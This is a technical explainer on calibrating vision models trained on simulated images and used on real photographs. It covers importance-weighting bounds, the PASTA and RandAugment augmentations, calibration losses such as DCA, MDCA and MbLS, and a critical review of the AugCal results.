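$$\left|\mathbb{E}_T[g]\right| \le \left|\mathbb{E}_S[g]\right| + \sqrt{(d_2 - 1)\,\mathrm{Var}_S(g)}$$

For the table, this bound is 0 + √(1 × 0.01) = 0.1, exactly the target gap. It can fall below one half and remains valid for averages, although it limits only the average gap, not the ECE. It also shows how augmentation can help, since the second term vanishes as $d_2$ approaches 1. But DCA mainly reduces the first term. Reducing the second also requires the model to be about equally overconfident on all images or, better, not overconfident on any.

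### What calibration at every image would demand

The best reply to the counterexample is to define the loss as the gap at each individual image, $L(x) = |g(x)|$, which makes the derivation valid. In the table, this loss is 0.1 on both halves of the source, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is √(2 × 0.01) = 0.14, which is above the target gap of 0.1.

This reply requires the model's confidence to match its probability of being right on every individual image. Joo and Klabjan (2024) point out in *IW-GAE* that labelled data can't show this probability directly, because each image has only one label. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of being right on an image, the single observed result is either right or wrong, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Joo and Klabjan therefore estimate accuracy for groups of images with similar confidence. They split the expected squared calibration error into the squared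 error in each group's estimated accuracy and the variation in true accuracy within the group. In the counterexample, all the source images form one group, whose accuracy of 0.9 is easy to estimate. But accuracy within the group has a standard deviation of 0.1, and this variation, which the group's average hides, produces the gap on the target.

DCA uses batch averages, so it does little to teach the model to separate easy images from hard ones. With random batches of 32 images, the size used for VisDA, a model with a constant confidence of 0.9 has an average DCA of about 0.042. A model with a confidence of 1.0 on easy images and 0.8 on hard ones has an average of about 0.040. The difference is small because most of the loss comes from chance variation between batches. Separating the two groups lowers a log loss on whether each prediction is right much more, from 0.325 to 0.250. The cross-entropy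 loss is more likely than DCA to teach the network to separate them.

Calibration at every image is an even stricter requirement on simulated data. The simulator fixes the class of every object, so if each image has only one correct label, a given model's prediction for it is either certainly right or certainly wrong. To be calibrated at every image, the model must then always be right with a confidence of 1, including on new images. A network can come close to this on images it has memorised, but the bound concerns all simulated images. A model that learned the true label probabilities wouldn't need AugCal because, according to Pampari and Ermon, it would be calibrated on both source and target.

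Multicalibration is a compromise between these two extremes. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, define it through a chosen class of functions $h$, which can pick out groups of images or ranges of confidence. For confidence scores, the condition is

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[h(x)\,(\text{confidence} - \text{correct})\big]\right| < \alpha \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in the class}$$

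where "correct" is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. If the importance weight is one of these functions, the weighting formula guarantees that the average gap on the target is also below α. In the counterexample, a function that picks out the hard images is enough to expose the problem. *HappyMap* (2023) describes an earlier result of this kind by Kim and colleagues, which needs no target data during calibration.

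The difficulty is choosing a class of functions that contains the weights. Ye and Li conclude that the benefit under a shift depends on how well the class represents the weights. Their main simulation has seven variables, two of them yes-or-no groups. For street photographs, developers would need functions that pick out the simulated images most like real ones. If no simulated images resemble real ones, multicalibration can't help either.

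### Does augmentation bring the images closer?

AugCal also assumes that augmentation lowers $d_2$. Computing $d_2$ requires the probability of each image, which nobody knows, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between a trained model's features for real and simulated images. MMD compares the similarity of features across the two sets with the similarity within each set, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. They tested PASTA, which randomly perturbs an image's frequency spectrum, and RandAugment, which applies random changes such as brightness and contrast. The table gives MMD times 100.

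| Shift | No augmentation | PASTA | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA | 4.81 | 4.17 | 3.46 |
| GTAV to Cityscapes | 5.80 | 5.21 | 5.21 |

The two augmentations reduced the distance between the features by 13 and 28 per cent on VisDA, and each reduced it by 10 per cent on GTAV to Cityscapes, so most of the distance remained. The paper gives no measure of variation for these figures.

A smaller MMD doesn't imply a smaller $d_2$. Suppose one feature of the real images follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and in the simulated images it follows the same curve shifted to mean 1. With a common choice of kernel (the similarity function in MMD), the MMD is 0.42 and $d_2$ is 2.7. If the simulated images are then changed so that the mean is 0 but the standard deviation is only 0.6, the MMD falls to 0.19 while $d_2$ becomes infinite. This can happen because MMD depends mainly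 on where most of the images are, while $d_2$ can depend on a few real images of a kind that is extremely rare among the simulated ones.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that MMD is an upper bound on $D_2$ if the importance weights are bounded. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), which uses importance weights to fit a temperature, warns that the weights may not always be bounded. For their claim, Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite *Practical Bounds of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Using Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Wang and Tay, 2022). That paper constructs two special classes of functions to bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the Rényi divergence of order 1. $D_2$ is never smaller than this divergence and can be much larger, so an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence need not be an upper bound on $D_2$.

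Taken literally, the claim would also imply, implausibly, that there is almost no simulation-to-real problem to solve. An MMD of 0.058 would mean that $d_2$ is at most $2^{0.058}$, or 1.04, before any augmentation. The Cauchy–Schwarz form would then limit the target loss to 1.02 times the root-mean-square source loss.

Augmentation can even raise $d_2$. One of RandAugment's operations, solarize, inverts an image's bright pixels, and the result may resemble neither a game nor a photograph. If half of the augmented images were of a kind that never occurs in the target and the rest were unchanged, the weight of each unchanged image would double, and so would $d_2$. But more varied images may also cover some real photographs that the simulator missed, which could turn an infinite $d_2$ into a finite one. We can't tell from the MMD figures which effect is larger.

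### The drop in accuracy on real images

Penso and Goldberger have a different objection, which applies to importance weighting in general. They argue that existing methods use the unlabelled real images only to train a classifier that separates source from target, then calibrate on source images, and so assume too high an accuracy on the target. In tests on Office-Home, the average adaptive ECE was 22 to 30 per cent after calibration with two methods that fit a temperature using importance weights, compared with 14 to 17 per cent for a temperature fitted on unweighted source images.

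This objection would fail with the true weights, because the weighted source accuracy would equal the target accuracy. In the counterexample, the weighted accuracy is 0.5 × 0 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.8. Poor results must therefore come from a broken assumption or a poor estimate. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* lists four possible causes: a change in the labelling rule, missing overlap, wrong weights, and a fit with too little data or too strong a constraint.

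The objection applies more directly to AugCal, which calibrates on simulated images without weighting them. If a model is right on 95 per cent of augmented simulated images but only 80 per cent of real ones, DCA pushes its mean confidence on the simulated images towards 95 per cent. Nothing in that loss lowers its confidence on real images to 80 per cent. Augmentation may help by making the simulated images harder, an effect the bound leaves out. The model is then right less often on those images, so DCA pushes its confidence towards a lower figure, which may be closer to its accuracy on real images.

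## How strong augmentation and calibration losses work

Strong augmentation changes the simulated images before the network trains on them. A calibration loss adds a penalty to the training objective for a gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy. Neither needs labels for the real images.

### From random simulators to augmented images

Augmentation of simulated images grew out of domain randomisation. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained on simulated images to locate objects on a table. Every image had random object positions, textures, lights and camera angles, and up to ten extra objects as distractions. The textures were unrealistic plain colours, gradients and checkerboards. Tobin and colleagues reasoned that if the simulator varies enough, the network may handle real images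 as one more variation. On 480 webcam images, it located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. The network gave positions without confidence scores, so the experiment shows that accuracy can carry over to real images but does not test calibration.

Domain randomisation requires access to the simulator. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) describes data augmentation as a very similar approach, limited to changes that developers can make after rendering. Anyone who has only a finished set of images, such as GTAV, therefore depends on augmentation, which can alter an image's colours, contrast and fine texture but can't move the sun or the camera.

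### RandAugment

*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) alters each training image with *N* operations drawn at random, with equal probability, from a list of 14 that includes rotation, shearing and changes of brightness. It applies them one after another, all at the same strength *M*. These two numbers replace the 30 or more settings of earlier methods. The best strength was higher for larger networks and larger training sets, so a setting tuned on small photographs may be too weak for GTAV.

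For AugCal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues keep only operations that change colour and brightness. Their segmentation models already receive suitable geometric changes, and on VisDA a fixed central crop worked better than random ones. Eight operations remain:

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| AutoContrast | stretches brightness to the full range |
| Equalize | spreads brightness levels evenly |
| Contrast, Brightness, Sharpness | change the named property |
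| Posterize | reduces the number of colour levels |
| Solarize | inverts the bright pixels |
| SolarizeAdd | brightens the dark pixels |

None of the operations moves an object, so the label of every pixel stays correct. The settings are *N* = 8 and *M* = 30. If the draws are independent, as in the original method, an image receives about five different operations on average, some more than once.

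An augmentation strength of 30 can mean different things, depending on the scale. Cubuk and colleagues define a scale with a maximum of 10, although some of their experiments go up to 30. Other researchers set the maximum at 30. Anyone copying the setting has to check which scale the software uses.

A long chain of operations can also quickly degrade an image until it no longer resembles natural data, as *AugMix* (2019) warns. AugMix therefore runs several chains in parallel and blends their results in random proportions. It also adds a consistency loss, which penalises differences between the network's predictions for different versions of the same image. AugCal's eight-step chain uses neither the blending nor the consistency loss.

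### PASTA

PASTA (Chattopadhyay, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2022) targets a difference in how much fine detail varies within rendered and real images. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, which are regular light and dark stripes. Wide stripes (low frequencies) make up the large areas of an image, and narrow stripes (high frequencies) make up fine texture and sharp edges. Each wave has an amplitude, the strength of its stripes, and a phase, their position. High-frequency amplitudes varied much less within rendered GTAV images than within photographs from three real driving datasets, probably because rendered surfaces such as roads have too little fine texture.

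PASTA adds the missing variation in four steps. It takes the Fourier transform of each colour channel, multiplies every amplitude by a random number, keeps the phases, and applies the inverse transform to get an image back. The random multiplier comes from a bell curve centred on 1:

$$\hat{A}[m,n] = \epsilon[m,n]\,A[m,n] \qquad\qquad \epsilon[m,n] \sim \mathcal{N}\big(1,\ \sigma^2[m,n]\big)$$

$$\sigma = (\alpha f)^{k} + \beta$$

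Here *m* and *n* are the vertical and horizontal frequencies of a wave, and σ is its noise level. The quantity *f* is the wave's distance from zero frequency divided by the distance from zero frequency to the corner of the spectrum, where the finest diagonal stripes are, so it runs from 0 to 1. The published settings (α = 3, β = 0.25, *k* = 2) give σ = 9*f*² + 0.25.

| Frequency | Noise level σ | Range of about two thirds of multipliers | Negative multipliers |
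|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.25 | 0.75 to 1.25 | almost none |
| Halfway to the corner | 2.5 | −1.5 to 3.5 | 34 per cent |
| Corner | 9.25 | −8.25 to 10.25 | 46 per cent |

The wave at zero frequency is the average brightness of a colour channel. PASTA typically changes it by up to a quarter, which makes the image lighter or darker and can tint it. Waves longer than about 14 pixels get a noise level of at most 0.34, so a car or a strip of sidewalk in the foreground keeps its shape. Halfway from the centre of the spectrum to its corner, waves are about three pixels long and the noise is larger than the signal. Random grain therefore hides the game's asphalt texture, and the network can't use it to recognise a road.

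The image stays recognisable because PASTA applies the strongest relative noise to the frequencies with the smallest amplitudes. In natural images, amplitude falls roughly as a power of frequency. If it is proportional to 1/*f*, the corner of the spectrum has 3.7 times the relative noise of the halfway point but only 1.85 times the absolute noise, because its amplitude is half as large. The noise degrades small objects more than large ones. A distant traffic sign a few pixels wide consists largely of high frequencies, so PASTA may hide it in grain while leaving its label unchanged.

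The method also changes the phase more than its description suggests. Multiplying a wave by a negative number swaps its light and dark stripes, which is the same as shifting its phase by half a cycle. The table shows that a third or more of the multipliers in the upper half of the frequency range are negative. Only the low frequencies, which carry the large shapes, reliably keep their phase.

The PASTA paper tests whether the noise has to grow with frequency. The test model is a convolutional network (ResNet-50) trained on GTAV without adaptation, and the scores are averages over the three real driving datasets.

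| Training images | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Published baseline | 27.4 |
| RandAugment | 34.5 |
| PASTA | 43.8 |
| PASTA with more noise at low frequencies | 8.9 |

Uniform noise (α = 0) scored 3.9 points below PASTA. If that figure is also an average over the three datasets, uniform noise reached about 40 mIoU. Roughly three quarters of PASTA's gain would then come from adding mild noise at all frequencies, and a quarter from the stronger noise at high frequencies. Making the noise stronger at low frequencies instead greatly reduced performance, presumably because it destroys the large shapes in the image.

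PASTA doesn't always beat RandAugment. In a car-detection test with ResNet-101, RandAugment did better, and using both did best. Stronger segmentation networks gain less from PASTA. For an HRDA transformer trained only on simulated images, PASTA raised mIoU on Cityscapes from 53.0 to 57.2.

### Variety against resemblance

The argument for AugCal holds only if augmentation brings simulated images closer to real ones. Results on style transfer suggest that variety matters more, at least for accuracy. In *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) redrew GTAV images in the styles of paintings by adjusting the mean and variance of each image's internal features to match those of a painting. They then trained a small network, ResNet-18, and averaged its mIoU over the same three real driving datasets.

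Training on plain GTAV images gave 23.1 mIoU, and training on images in styles from 10,000 paintings gave 32.5. A larger pool of styles helped more than redrawing each image several times in the same 15 styles. With only 15 styles and one version per image, style transfer did about as well as ordinary random colour changes. The complexity of the paintings' textures made almost no difference, with scores of 32.1 to 32.2 for simple, medium and complex textures.

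Eisenhardt and colleagues also took styles from the real driving photographs, but these worked less well than the paintings. This suggests that resemblance to the target isn't what matters. A network that has seen a road in thousands of unrelated textures has to recognise it by shape and position, which also works on a real road. The comparison is limited because matching means and variances may leave most of the difference in fine detail unchanged, and the study doesn't measure the distance between the image sets.

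It also doesn't measure calibration, where resemblance may matter more. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, discuss an earlier method that uses randomly augmented validation images to fit a correction to the model's confidence. They point out that the correction generalises only as far as the augmentations capture the shift that occurs in use.

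### What augmentation does to calibration

Augmentation can reduce overconfidence by raising accuracy on real images without raising confidence. It can also lower confidence, because it makes the training images harder and the network's mistakes on them stop the logits from growing. In the earlier example of pixels that look like road, the logits shrink once more than about 7 per cent of those pixels are really sidewalk. An augmentation that raises this share from 1 to 10 per cent therefore lowers confidence without any calibration loss.

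Augmentation that is too strong can make a network underconfident. The augmentation in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removes high frequencies instead of randomising them. It splits some of the training images into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards fine detail as JPEG compression does. The reasoning, similar to PASTA's, is that shifts mostly alter high frequencies, which networks use as shortcuts. However, strong filtering also removed details that separate similar classes, which made the network underconfident on images from the training distribution.

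Underconfidence can also build up when developers combine methods. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) examines ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. Ensembles and augmentation each improved calibration, but together they could make it worse when the augmentation softened labels, as mixup does.

Averaging explains part of this. Suppose there are only two classes, and one network gives road a probability of 0.9 while another gives sidewalk 0.6. Their average gives road 0.65, but their mean confidence is 0.75. An ensemble can never be more confident than its members are on average, and it is usually more accurate than they are. If mixup has already lowered the members' confidence to match their accuracy, the ensemble will be underconfident. RandAugment and PASTA don't change the labels, so they don't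 lower confidence the way mixup does.

*Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) found that training each network in an ensemble with a different augmentation, plus a random share of unaugmented images, improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data. The unaugmented images protected calibration on familiar data.

These studies offer only indirect evidence about simulated images. Wen and colleagues report results on CIFAR and ImageNet, and AugMix addresses artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. Roschewitz and colleagues caution that findings on artificial shifts may not hold on realistic ones. Across eight tasks with real shifts, they also found that improving calibration under a shift often worsens it on data like the training data. That trade-off matters little here, since nobody needs the finished model to label simulated images.

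### DCA: confidence against accuracy in a batch

A calibration loss acts on the confidence scores directly. AugCal's default is DCA, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2020 for medical images. For a batch of *N* predictions,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DCA}} = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{correct}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{p}_i\right|$$

where correct is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Take a batch of ten simulated images with a mean confidence of 0.97. If nine predictions are right, DCA is |0.9 − 0.97| = 0.07, and training lowers it by reducing confidence. If all ten are right, DCA is |1 − 0.97| = 0.03, and training lowers it by raising confidence.

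DCA affects training only through confidence, because a small change in the weights usually leaves every predicted class the same and so the accuracy term has no gradient. In an overconfident batch, the DCA gradient on the top logit is *p*(1 − *p*) for a prediction with confidence *p*, whether the prediction is right or wrong. This leaves out the division by *N*, which also applies to cross-entropy. The table gives the DCA and cross-entropy gradients at a confidence of 0.97 and a DCA weight of 1, the weight used in AugCal. A positive gradient means that training lowers the logit.

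| Prediction | Batch | Cross-entropy | DCA | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Overconfident | −0.030 | +0.029 | −0.001 |
| Wrong | Overconfident | +0.970 | +0.029 | +0.999 |
| Right | Underconfident | −0.030 | −0.029 | −0.059 |

In an overconfident batch, DCA almost exactly cancels cross-entropy's effect of raising the logits of right predictions. The two gradients sum to −(1 − *p*)², which is close to zero at high confidence, so these logits nearly stop growing. With a weight above about 1.03, DCA would start to reduce them. For wrong predictions, DCA adds very little to what cross-entropy already does. In an underconfident batch, DCA nearly doubles the growth of the logits.

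The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also determines which predictions DCA changes most. It is 0.24 at a confidence of 0.6 but only 0.01 at 0.99. DCA therefore acts mainly on uncertain predictions and hardly changes extremely confident ones, even when they are wrong.

### MDCA: the same comparison for each class

MDCA, which Hebbalaguppe and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares two averages for each of the *K* classes. One is the mean probability that the network gives the class, and the other is the share of the batch that really belongs to it:

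$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MDCA}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{i,k} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_{i,k}\right|$$

MDCA uses all the class probabilities, whereas DCA uses only the highest, so MDCA can detect that a network gives traffic signs too little probability overall, even if the network never predicts them. But MDCA doesn't measure accuracy, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a batch has five road pixels and five sidewalk pixels, and the network mislabels one of each, with a confidence of 0.97 in all ten labels. The mean probability of road is 0.5, which equals its true share, so MDCA is zero, while DCA is |0.8 − 0.97| = 0.17. On a street, the network mistakes sidewalk for road more often than the reverse, so MDCA would detect part of the problem.

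### Limits on the logits and softer targets

Margin-based label smoothing (MbLS), from Liu and colleagues in 2022, makes no comparison with accuracy. It penalises any logit that lies more than a margin *m* below the highest one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MbLS}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\ z_{\max} - z_k - m\big)$$

AugCal penalizes gaps between the top logit and the others only when they exceed a margin of 10, and it gives this penalty a weight of 0.1. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 incur no penalty because their largest gap is 4. With 19 classes and every other logit exactly 10 below the top one, confidence is 0.9992, so the penalty starts only when the network is almost certain. It limits extreme logits, but by itself it doesn't bring confidence down close to the accuracy on real images.

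Ordinary label smoothing is stricter. Its target is

$$\tilde{y} = (1-\lambda)\,y + \frac{\lambda}{K}$$

With λ = 0.05 and 19 classes, the target is 0.953 for the true class and 0.003 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the top logit is 5.9 above the rest, so widening the gap further raises the loss even for a network that makes no mistakes. MbLS, by contrast, does not penalize gaps below its margin.

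Focal loss keeps the original label and scales down the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{focal}} = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the true class. Roschewitz and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign. At a probability of 0.9 and γ = 3, the gradient on the true class's logit is about 260 times smaller than with cross-entropy, so the logits grow very slowly beyond that point. Focal loss also distorts predictions on images that are inherently ambiguous. If there are two classes and one has a true probability of 0.9, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives that class a probability of about 0.65. DCA would favour 0.9 for a batch of such images.

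The next table gives the confidence that each method leads to if the network is right on every training image and training continues indefinitely. It assumes 19 classes.

| Training objective | Final confidence |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 |
| Cross-entropy with DCA | 1 |
| Cross-entropy with MDCA | 1 |
| Cross-entropy with MbLS, margin 10 | 0.9992 |
| Label smoothing, λ = 0.05 | 0.953 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 1, but very slowly |

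None of these values depends on the network's accuracy on real images. Label smoothing limits confidence most, but Zhu and colleagues found that it makes mistakes harder to detect.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models and tested label smoothing, focal loss and entropy regularisation on real shifts, such as new hospital scanners and new locations for wildlife cameras. Entropy regularisation favours predictions that spread probability over the classes, the reverse of the entropy minimisation that some adaptation methods apply to real images. Combining it with label smoothing gave the best-calibrated probabilities under a shift when confidence was not corrected after training. Correcting confidence after training removed the need for calibration methods during training. Fine-tuning a foundation model improved calibration regardless of the method used. The study did not test simulated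 training images, DCA, MDCA or MbLS.

### Why DCA may need augmented images

The batch of ten suggests a reason to combine DCA with augmentation. DCA can restrain confidence only while the network still makes mistakes on its training images. Once the network gets them all right, both DCA and cross-entropy raise confidence towards 1. Augmentation makes the images harder to fit, so the network keeps making mistakes and DCA's target for confidence stays below 1. This explanation is an inference from the formula. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead say that augmentation helps by bringing simulated images closer to real ones.

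If this inference is right, DCA without augmentation should help more in segmentation than on VisDA, because street scenes contain blurred boundaries and tiny distant objects that a network may never label perfectly. The VisDA source images are renderings of single objects, which a large network can probably fit almost completely.

To correct overconfidence, augmented images don't have to look real, but the network should be right on them about as often as on real ones. If it is right on 88 per cent of real images, an augmentation that leaves accuracy on simulated images at 97 per cent restrains confidence too little, and one that lowers it to 70 per cent could cause underconfidence. To choose the strength this way, developers need labels for real images or a good estimate of the network's accuracy on them. Even then, a network with the same average accuracy on augmented and real images may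 not have the same average confidence on both.

Zhang and colleagues use a calibration loss differently. They compute it on the unfiltered training images, to protect calibration there, and treat it as a constraint instead of adding it with a weight. Let $g$ be the gradient of the main loss on the mixed set of filtered and unfiltered images, and $c$ the gradient of the calibration loss. If the two conflict, meaning that $g \cdot c$ is negative, the method removes the conflicting part:

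$$g_{\text{final}} = g - \frac{g \cdot c}{\lVert c \rVert^2}\, c$$

For example, if $g$ = (2, −1) and $c$ = (0, 1), the result is (2, 0). A small enough step in this direction doesn't increase the calibration loss, apart from a second-order error. The full method lowered calibration error by 40 per cent on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images that differ between hospitals. The method suits a model that has to work on both familiar and shifted images. For a model trained on simulated images and used only on real ones, calibration on the unfiltered training images doesn't matter in itself, which is a reason to compute the loss on augmented images, as AugCal does.

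### Object detectors

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Munir and colleagues on calibrating detectors under a shift as a precedent for using calibration losses in training. To adapt a loss such as DCA from classifiers to detectors, researchers must make several decisions, starting with what counts as a correct prediction. They usually require a minimum overlap between the predicted box and the true one. Suppose a detector outputs ten boxes with a mean score of 0.8. If eight overlap enough to count as correct at a threshold of 0.5, accuracy is also 0.8 and DCA is zero. If only five do at a threshold of 0.75, DCA is 0.3 for the same boxes and scores.

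Missed objects don't count towards calibration error, because an object without a box has no confidence score. A detector could be perfectly calibrated and still overlook half the pedestrians. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detection under domain shift, accounts for this by defining the task as minimising the detection loss on the target while keeping ECE below a limit and finding nearly as large a share of the objects as on the source. The definition is useful for evaluation, but developers can't check the ECE condition during training without labels for the target images.

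Deshmukh and colleagues also explain why correcting the final scores isn't enough. Many detectors first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify them. If the shift makes the first stage miss a car, no change to the second stage can recover it. Adapting the first stage changes which regions the second one receives, so scores calibrated beforehand may no longer be calibrated.

Researchers already test how well detectors transfer from simulated to real images by training them on Sim10K, which has about 10,000 street images from the same game as GTAV, and testing car detection on Cityscapes. The PASTA paper reports that a detector with ResNet-50 reaches an average precision of 39.4 without strong augmentation, 52.8 with RandAugment, 56.3 with PASTA and 58.3 with both. Average precision uses the scores only to rank the boxes, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.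 A calibration study on this pair of datasets would need to report both the ECE at a stated overlap threshold and the share of cars the detector finds.

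## What happened when augmentation and a calibration loss were combined

AugCal trains a network on strongly augmented simulated images and adds a calibration loss on the same images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues (ICLR 2024) compared six adapted models with and without it. In all six comparisons, AugCal improved calibration and how well confidence ranked mistakes below correct predictions. But the gains were small for the most accurate segmentation model, and confidence in mistakes stayed very high.

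### The training step

Each training step uses a few labelled simulated images and a few unlabelled real ones. AugCal replaces the simulated images with augmented versions and then minimises the sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(\mathrm{Aug}(x^S), y^S\big) + \lambda_{\mathrm{UDA}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UDA}}\big(x^T, \mathrm{Aug}(x^S), y^S\big) + \lambda_{\mathrm{CAL}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAL}}\big(\mathrm{Aug}(x^S), y^S\big)$$

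Here $x^S$ and $y^S$ are the simulated images and their labels, and $x^T$ are the real images. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is the adaptation loss, which also receives the augmented images, so adversarial training, for example, matches real features to those of augmented simulated images. The third is the calibration loss. Only the adaptation loss uses the real images. By default, the augmentation is PASTA and the calibration loss is DCA with a weight of 1. The trained network needs no extra computation at inference.

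Chance accounts for most of DCA in a VisDA batch of 32 images. It should matter less in segmentation, where a batch has about 2.1 million pixels, although they come from only two simulated images.

### Six comparisons

For GTAV to Cityscapes, Chattopadhyay and colleagues added AugCal to two methods: entropy minimisation and the stronger HRDA, which uses pseudo-labels. For VisDA, they added it to SDAT, an adversarial method that also looks for a flat minimum of the loss on the simulated images. They tested each method with a convolutional network and a transformer, and scored the segmentation models after the last training step.

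The table shows each score without and with AugCal. Accuracy is mIoU for Cityscapes and mean class accuracy for VisDA.

| Base method and network | Accuracy | ECE | OC | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation, transformer | 65.7 → 70.3 | 5.34 → 3.43 | 82.8 → 82.8 | 45.9 → 62.7 |
| Entropy minimisation, convolutional | 47.8 → 50.0 | 4.93 → 3.21 | 75.8 → 74.3 | 48.9 → 52.1 |
| HRDA, transformer | 75.6 → 75.9 | 2.86 → 2.45 | 89.7 → 88.3 | 68.9 → 70.4 |
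| HRDA, convolutional | 64.1 → 64.0 | 3.52 → 2.55 | 86.5 → 84.1 | 63.2 → 65.4 |
| SDAT, transformer | 92.5 → 92.9 | 7.67 → 6.84 | 89.1 → 85.7 | 63.8 → 67.8 |
| SDAT, convolutional | 81.0 → 84.3 | 14.32 → 11.89 | 82.8 → 81.1 | 46.9 → 53.3 |

The error bars for segmentation describe variation between test photographs. By that measure, the HRDA transformer's ECE fell by about three standard errors, but this doesn't show whether a second training run would give the same result, and the mIoU scores have no error bars. The error bars for VisDA describe variation between three training runs, which is more useful, but they make the results less certain. The SDAT transformer's ECE and PRR each improved by less than two standard errors of the difference, and none of the four changes for the convolutional network was that large.

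ECE fell in all six comparisons, which is stronger evidence than any single row. If AugCal had no effect, this would happen only about once in 64 tries. In a partial repeat, done for another experiment, the same team retrained the VisDA transformer on 80 per cent of the simulated images, and AugCal again lowered ECE (from 8.13 to 7.24) and raised PRR (from 63.9 to 66.5).

AugCal's effect on accuracy is less clear. It raised the HRDA transformer's score by 0.3 points over the team's own rerun of the base method, but the resulting 75.9 mIoU is the same as the published score without AugCal. On VisDA, the base methods' published accuracies are 92.8 per cent for the transformer and 86.9 for the convolutional network, so AugCal roughly matched one and stayed below the other. The results support the claim that AugCal preserves accuracy, but only those with entropy minimisation give much reason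 to think it raises accuracy.

HRDA with the convolutional network is the clearest test of calibration, because ECE fell by 28 per cent while accuracy hardly changed. Confidence on mistakes also fell, and PRR rose by 2.2 points. AugCal therefore changed the confidence scores themselves. Negative log-likelihood or the Brier score would have made it easier to judge whether it did so for the other models.

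### Smaller gains on the stronger method

With transformers, AugCal cut ECE by 36 per cent for entropy minimisation but only 14 per cent for HRDA, and raised PRR by 16.7 and 1.4 points respectively. Convolutional networks show the same pattern more weakly, with ECE cuts of 35 and 28 per cent and PRR gains of 3.2 and 2.2 points.

One likely reason is the weight of the adaptation loss. For entropy minimisation the weight is 0.001, so training is mostly on the simulated images, where DCA applies. For HRDA it is 1, and the pseudo-labels on real images keep raising confidence with no calibration loss to counter them. HRDA also already trains on augmented mixtures of simulated and real images, so further augmentation adds less.

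A developer would gain more by switching to a stronger base method than by adding AugCal to a weak one. With a transformer, entropy minimisation plus AugCal has lower accuracy, higher ECE and lower PRR than HRDA alone. HRDA is worse only in that it is more confident when it is wrong.

### Mistakes remain confident

With AugCal, the transformer trained with entropy minimisation had the largest gain in PRR, but its mean confidence on mistakes barely changed, from 82.83 to 82.80 per cent. It was more confident in a randomly chosen correct pixel than in a randomly chosen wrong one 81 per cent of the time (the AUROC), compared with 73 per cent without AugCal. Since the model stayed about as confident on its mistakes, the better ranking probably came from higher confidence on correct predictions. The share of pixels that the model labelled correctly with a confidence above 0.95 did rise, from 69.4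 to 72.7 per cent, although some of this reflects better accuracy.

OC may have fallen on individual pixels even though the overall figure did not change, if AugCal corrected the least confident mistakes. The unchanged figure also conflicts with IC-ECE, which fell by 4.8 points for the same model.

The other models' average confidence in their mistakes fell by only 1.4 to 3.4 points. With AugCal, OC was still above 80 per cent in five of the six comparisons, and in the sixth it was already 75.8 per cent without AugCal. For the HRDA transformer, an OC of 88.3 per cent means that at least half of the mistakes have a confidence above 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent without AugCal. A fixed alarm threshold that missed most of this model's mistakes before AugCal would probably still miss most of them.

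### Augmentation alone and DCA alone

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also trained transformers with only one of AugCal's two parts. The Cityscapes models use entropy minimisation and the VisDA models use SDAT.

| Training | mIoU, Cityscapes | IC-ECE, Cityscapes | PRR, Cityscapes | IC-ECE, VisDA | PRR, VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base method | 65.7 | 77.7 | 45.9 | 91.5 | 63.8 |
| With PASTA only | 67.6 | 77.6 | 48.1 | 90.5 | 65.7 |
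| With DCA only | 68.7 | 75.9 | 52.5 | 91.2 | 66.6 |
| With both | 70.3 | 73.0 | 62.7 | 89.3 | 67.8 |

On Cityscapes, PASTA alone raised PRR by 2.1 points and DCA alone raised it by 6.6, but together they raised it by 16.7, nearly twice the sum. IC-ECE fell by 0.1 points with PASTA, 1.9 with DCA, and 4.8 with both. The combined gain in mIoU was only the sum of the separate gains. PASTA and DCA therefore seem to strengthen each other's effect on confidence but not on accuracy.

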